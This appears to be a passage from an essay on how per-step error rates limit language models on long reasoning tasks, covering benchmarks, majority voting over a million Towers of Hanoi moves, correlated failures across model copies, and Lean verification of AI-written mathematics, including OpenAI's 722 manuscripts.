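Researchers can estimate the error rate per step in artificial tasks because they decide how many steps depend on each other. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tested five models on three kinds of task with 5 to 50 steps, and accuracy fell roughly as it would if every step had the same chance of failing. On one kind of task, a Claude model got 98.7% of steps right and a weaker model got 63.4%. At those rates, the Claude model has a 52% chance of completing 50 steps without an error, while the weaker model has a 10% chance of completing five. On another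 kind of task, all five models went wrong after three or four steps on average, and changing the instructions didn't help.

The error rate per step isn't always constant. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested models on tasks that required tracking a changing state for up to 60 steps. The error rate rose by about a tenth of a percentage point with each step, and an error at one step made an error at the next step more likely. Even if the first step never failed, a rise of this size would leave only a 16% chance of completing 60 steps without an error.

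Models that write out their reasoning before answering make far fewer errors. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could work out which items are equivalent. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. On large problems, two versions of V3 without written reasoning had error rates above 90%, and Gemini 3 Flash had about 22%. Reasoning models stayed below 1%, although their error rate still grew with the length of the chain.

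*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) fits the formula for independent steps to the results of reasoning models that count items in long texts, but notes that a good fit doesn't show that the errors are independent.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a failure that the formula can't explain. It tested seven models on algebra problems with 1 to 12 dependent steps, and every model scored zero by 11 or 12 steps. GPT-4o mini solved all the problems with up to four steps and none with five or more. The paper attributes this to compounding errors, but an error rate of 5% per step, its own example, would still leave a 54% chance of completing 12 steps. No constant rate could take a model from 100% to 0% with one extra step. More likely, problems beyond a certain length exceeded what the model could handle. Most of the models were small or old. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, most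 models stayed near perfect accuracy at 128 steps, so the kind of task seems to matter at least as much as its length.

### The argument over long puzzles

In 2025 researchers argued about whether failures on long chains of steps are failures of reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. The models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the researchers added more.

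Critics replied that the models had reached their output limits. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, reports that the model wrote less when the puzzles became too large, and interprets this as giving up on answers that would not fit. If a move takes about ten tokens, listing the moves for 15 disks takes more than 300,000 tokens, so the limit matters at that size. But seven disks need only about 1,300, so the limit can't explain a failure there unless the model had already used most of its tokens on reasoning.

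Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how reliably models carry out a plan, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words values between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word and asked for the running total of the values. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but without written reasoning, even the best of the open models they compared had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

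The models also made more errors per turn as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the increase doesn't come from old mistakes carrying over into the sum. To find the cause, they replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones, or with a mixture containing a chosen share of wrong ones. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text alone lowers accuracy somewhat. The models became less accurate as the share of wrong earlier answers increased.

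Sinha and colleagues suspect that this happens because training teaches a model to continue the text in front of it, and a text full of errors makes another error more likely. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reasoned in writing were barely affected. This is some evidence that models can check themselves, since working out an answer in writing gives them a chance to notice mistakes. The effect also means that an outside checker who corrects the record during a long job can prevent later errors as well as remove earlier ones.

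Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a reasoning model can carry out in a single answer before its chance of having made no errors falls to 50%. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4, the next best, completed 432. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 3,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 620. The table lists these figures beside the human ones.

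| Who | One step | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker model in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* | one step of an artificial task | about 1 in 3 |
| The Claude model in the same test | the same | 1 in 77 |
| People in Panko's sources | flipping a switch and similar acts | 1 in 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | looking up a number and adding it | 1 in 620 |
| GPT-5 | the same | 1 in 3,000 |
| Shanks, after his own checks | one digit operation | 1 in 200,000 |

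Adding a two-digit number to a running total takes about four digit operations, so GPT-5 made roughly one error per 12,000 digit operations. Shanks was still about 16 times more accurate, but he had practised for years and had each afternoon for checking, while GPT-5 worked in a single pass without an outside check. Models released since August 2025 are probably more accurate than GPT-5.

### Voting on a million steps

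The million-step voting run mentioned earlier solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, using a fairly small model without written reasoning. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant's AI lab, described the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published in November 2025.

The system makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains only the instructions and the current position of the disks, so the model has no growing record of old mistakes to imitate. The model replies with one move and the resulting position. The system discards any reply in the wrong format, because a formatting error may be a sign that the reasoning is also wrong. It repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, and passes the winning position on to the next call.

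Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence where the right answer wins gives a sequence where the wrong answer wins. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the right answer's total chance of winning is also (p/(1 − p))^k times the wrong answer's.

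The formula shows how much computation the puzzle needs at different error rates.

| Model's error rate per move | Lead required | Calls per move | Total calls | Chance of any wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million | 2.4% |

Without voting, a model that errs once in 1,000 moves would make about a thousand wrong moves in a million. With voting, a model a hundred times less accurate needs only about three times as many calls, so a small, cheap model was good enough.

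The calls have to be short, however. At an error rate of 1% per move, a model gets a block of 100 moves entirely right 37% of the time, but a block of 1,000 moves only about once in 23,000 attempts, so there would be almost no correct answers to vote for. Sinha and colleagues also found that combining several outputs from a smaller model didn't reproduce the gains from using a larger one.

Meyerson and colleagues assume that somebody has already divided the task into steps, and they leave open how a system could find a good division itself. Their method also requires that, at each step, the model is likely to give the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely. The Towers of Hanoi meets these conditions unusually well. A known rule gives the next move from the current position, and each move has only one right answer, so the system can count votes by checking which answers match exactly.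 A mathematician looking for a proof doesn't know the next step. Several steps may be right, and a wrong choice may not become apparent until much later.

A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, but they wanted a long task in which a single error makes the whole attempt fail.

The run is still evidence against the strongest form of the independence claim. All the votes came from copies of one model, and agreement of that kind misled Babbage's table makers, but here the result was right, as anyone can confirm by replaying the moves with a short program. Repeating the call was enough because the model's errors on such easy steps were mostly slips that varied from one attempt to the next.

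### How often copies fail together

On harder tasks, copies of one model agree much more than independent workers would. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that an agent's runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases in METR's data. Independent runs would have done so in about 60% of cases. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore likely to fail it again, and trying several times helps less than the voting formula suggests.

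Alfredo Merlet Echavarría measured the same thing by asking how long a task can be if four runs must have at least a 50% chance of all succeeding. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that this horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single run. It would be four times shorter if the failure rate were constant and the tasks were equally difficult.

Using different models is a better precaution, but they can make the same mistakes too. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, agents built on models from different companies made the same mistake about triangles in circles. Another example is the exposition for Buzzard's Fermat project, described in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*.

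The text was about finite flat group schemes, objects from algebraic geometry. Claude Fable and ChatGPT, models from two companies, wrote it together and described a standard construction wrongly. Buzzard, a specialist, missed the mistake when he read the text, and it went unnoticed until the formalization tool produced its counterexample.

Buzzard was struck that the tool had proved the claim false, which left the author nothing to argue about. Referees usually report only that they could not follow a step. This is a single case, and nobody knows how many errors the tool would miss, but it allows three checks to be compared on the same text.

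He applied the lesson a few days later, on 11 July, when a colleague told him that OpenAI's model Sol had found a counterexample to a question Alexander Grothendieck had asked about 60 years earlier, and sent him a 12-page explanation. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the same rule holds for group schemes, and the counterexample was a group scheme of order 4 that breaks it. Buzzard replied that he wasn't reading informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had one, 1,076 lines long, written by Claude Fable.

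He confirmed in less than five minutes that the theorem used only definitions from Lean's main library, that it matched his colleague's claim, and that the proof compiled. He had once spent a week on the question himself.

Longer arguments can pass through the same process. In May 2026 ChatGPT disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often one distance can occur among a given number of points in the plane. Mathematicians with early access had checked the argument and believed it. Within a week, another company's system had formalized it, but its version assumed a theorem from the 1960s whose proof takes more than 100 pages. By 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had used Sol to produce a complete formalization that assumes only the axioms, which confirmed the mathematicians' conclusion. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks.

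### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, giving outsiders a much larger sample of long machine reasoning to examine. The manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

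About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, roughly 155 had a Lean proof and 215 did not. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians advised the company on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

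Besides withdrawing three manuscripts because of the sign error, OpenAI revised 14 others. According to Infobae, the changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and a fix to an outdated citation. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own internal audit with finding the problems, but a later Infobae article says outside experts found the sign error. If OpenAI is right, its audit caught the problems, but only after publication.

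These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. In his reviews, Bergman found serious errors in a third of ordinary papers in ring theory. If the 215 or so results without a formal proof were equally unreliable, about 70 would contain a serious error. Either the model makes fewer serious errors than human authors do, or most of its errors are still undiscovered. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the part without a Lean proof.

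Few people seem to have read many of the manuscripts closely. Buzzard looked at thirty in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other authors better. An error can last a long time in a text that specialists can't follow or don't care to read, as one did in Baker's paper.

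Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. The number of convincing but wrong proofs that the company rejected before the release would be even more useful. Without it, nobody can work out how often the model goes wrong, just as nobody can count the faulty proofs that human authors discard before publication.

Earlier releases were small enough for closer checking. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In February, the First Proof challenge gave AI systems ten research problems and a week to solve them. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, estimated that the company's model had solved at least five. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest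 math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported less impressive results across all the entrants.

### Models and human calculators

Shanks's known errors all came after the 530th place, and models' error rates also tend to rise as a task gets longer. Shanks may have been hurrying or losing his close vision. Models make more errors because their text keeps growing and their earlier mistakes in it lead to new ones, not because they get tired.

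A fresh start therefore helps a model more than it would help a person. In Meyerson and colleagues' system, the millionth call is as reliable as the first, because no call includes the history of earlier ones. Mackworth's volunteers, by contrast, lost some of their attention within half an hour. But a fresh start removes everything the model had learned about the problem, apart from what the system passes on. This does no harm in the Towers of Hanoi, where only the position of the disks matters. A long proof requires choosing what to keep, and the Tsinghua agent that worked for nine days had its notes condensed 606 times. A mistake in the notes would affect all the later work, like a wrong line that Shanks had copied.

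Second opinions are also much easier to get from models. Maskelyne paid an extra £75 a year to have every table calculated twice, whereas a model can answer the same question again in seconds. But he dismissed two of his computers for copying from each other, and the answers from two copies of a model are not fully independent either, because the copies have the same training. Maskelyne could move his computers further apart, and the nearest equivalent for a model is to use one from another company, trained as far as possible on different data, or to use a mechanical check.

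Human authors and referees work at comparable speeds, so a referee can usually keep up. OpenAI's model, however, took the equivalent of about three hours per result to produce its 722 manuscripts. Refereeing them all once would take more than three and a half years of full-time work at ten hours each, the highest average that Greiffenhagen's interviewees gave, and that would cover only a quick reading for trouble spots. By contrast, Buzzard spent five minutes with a Lean file, because he had to read only the statement and could leave the proof to the kernel.
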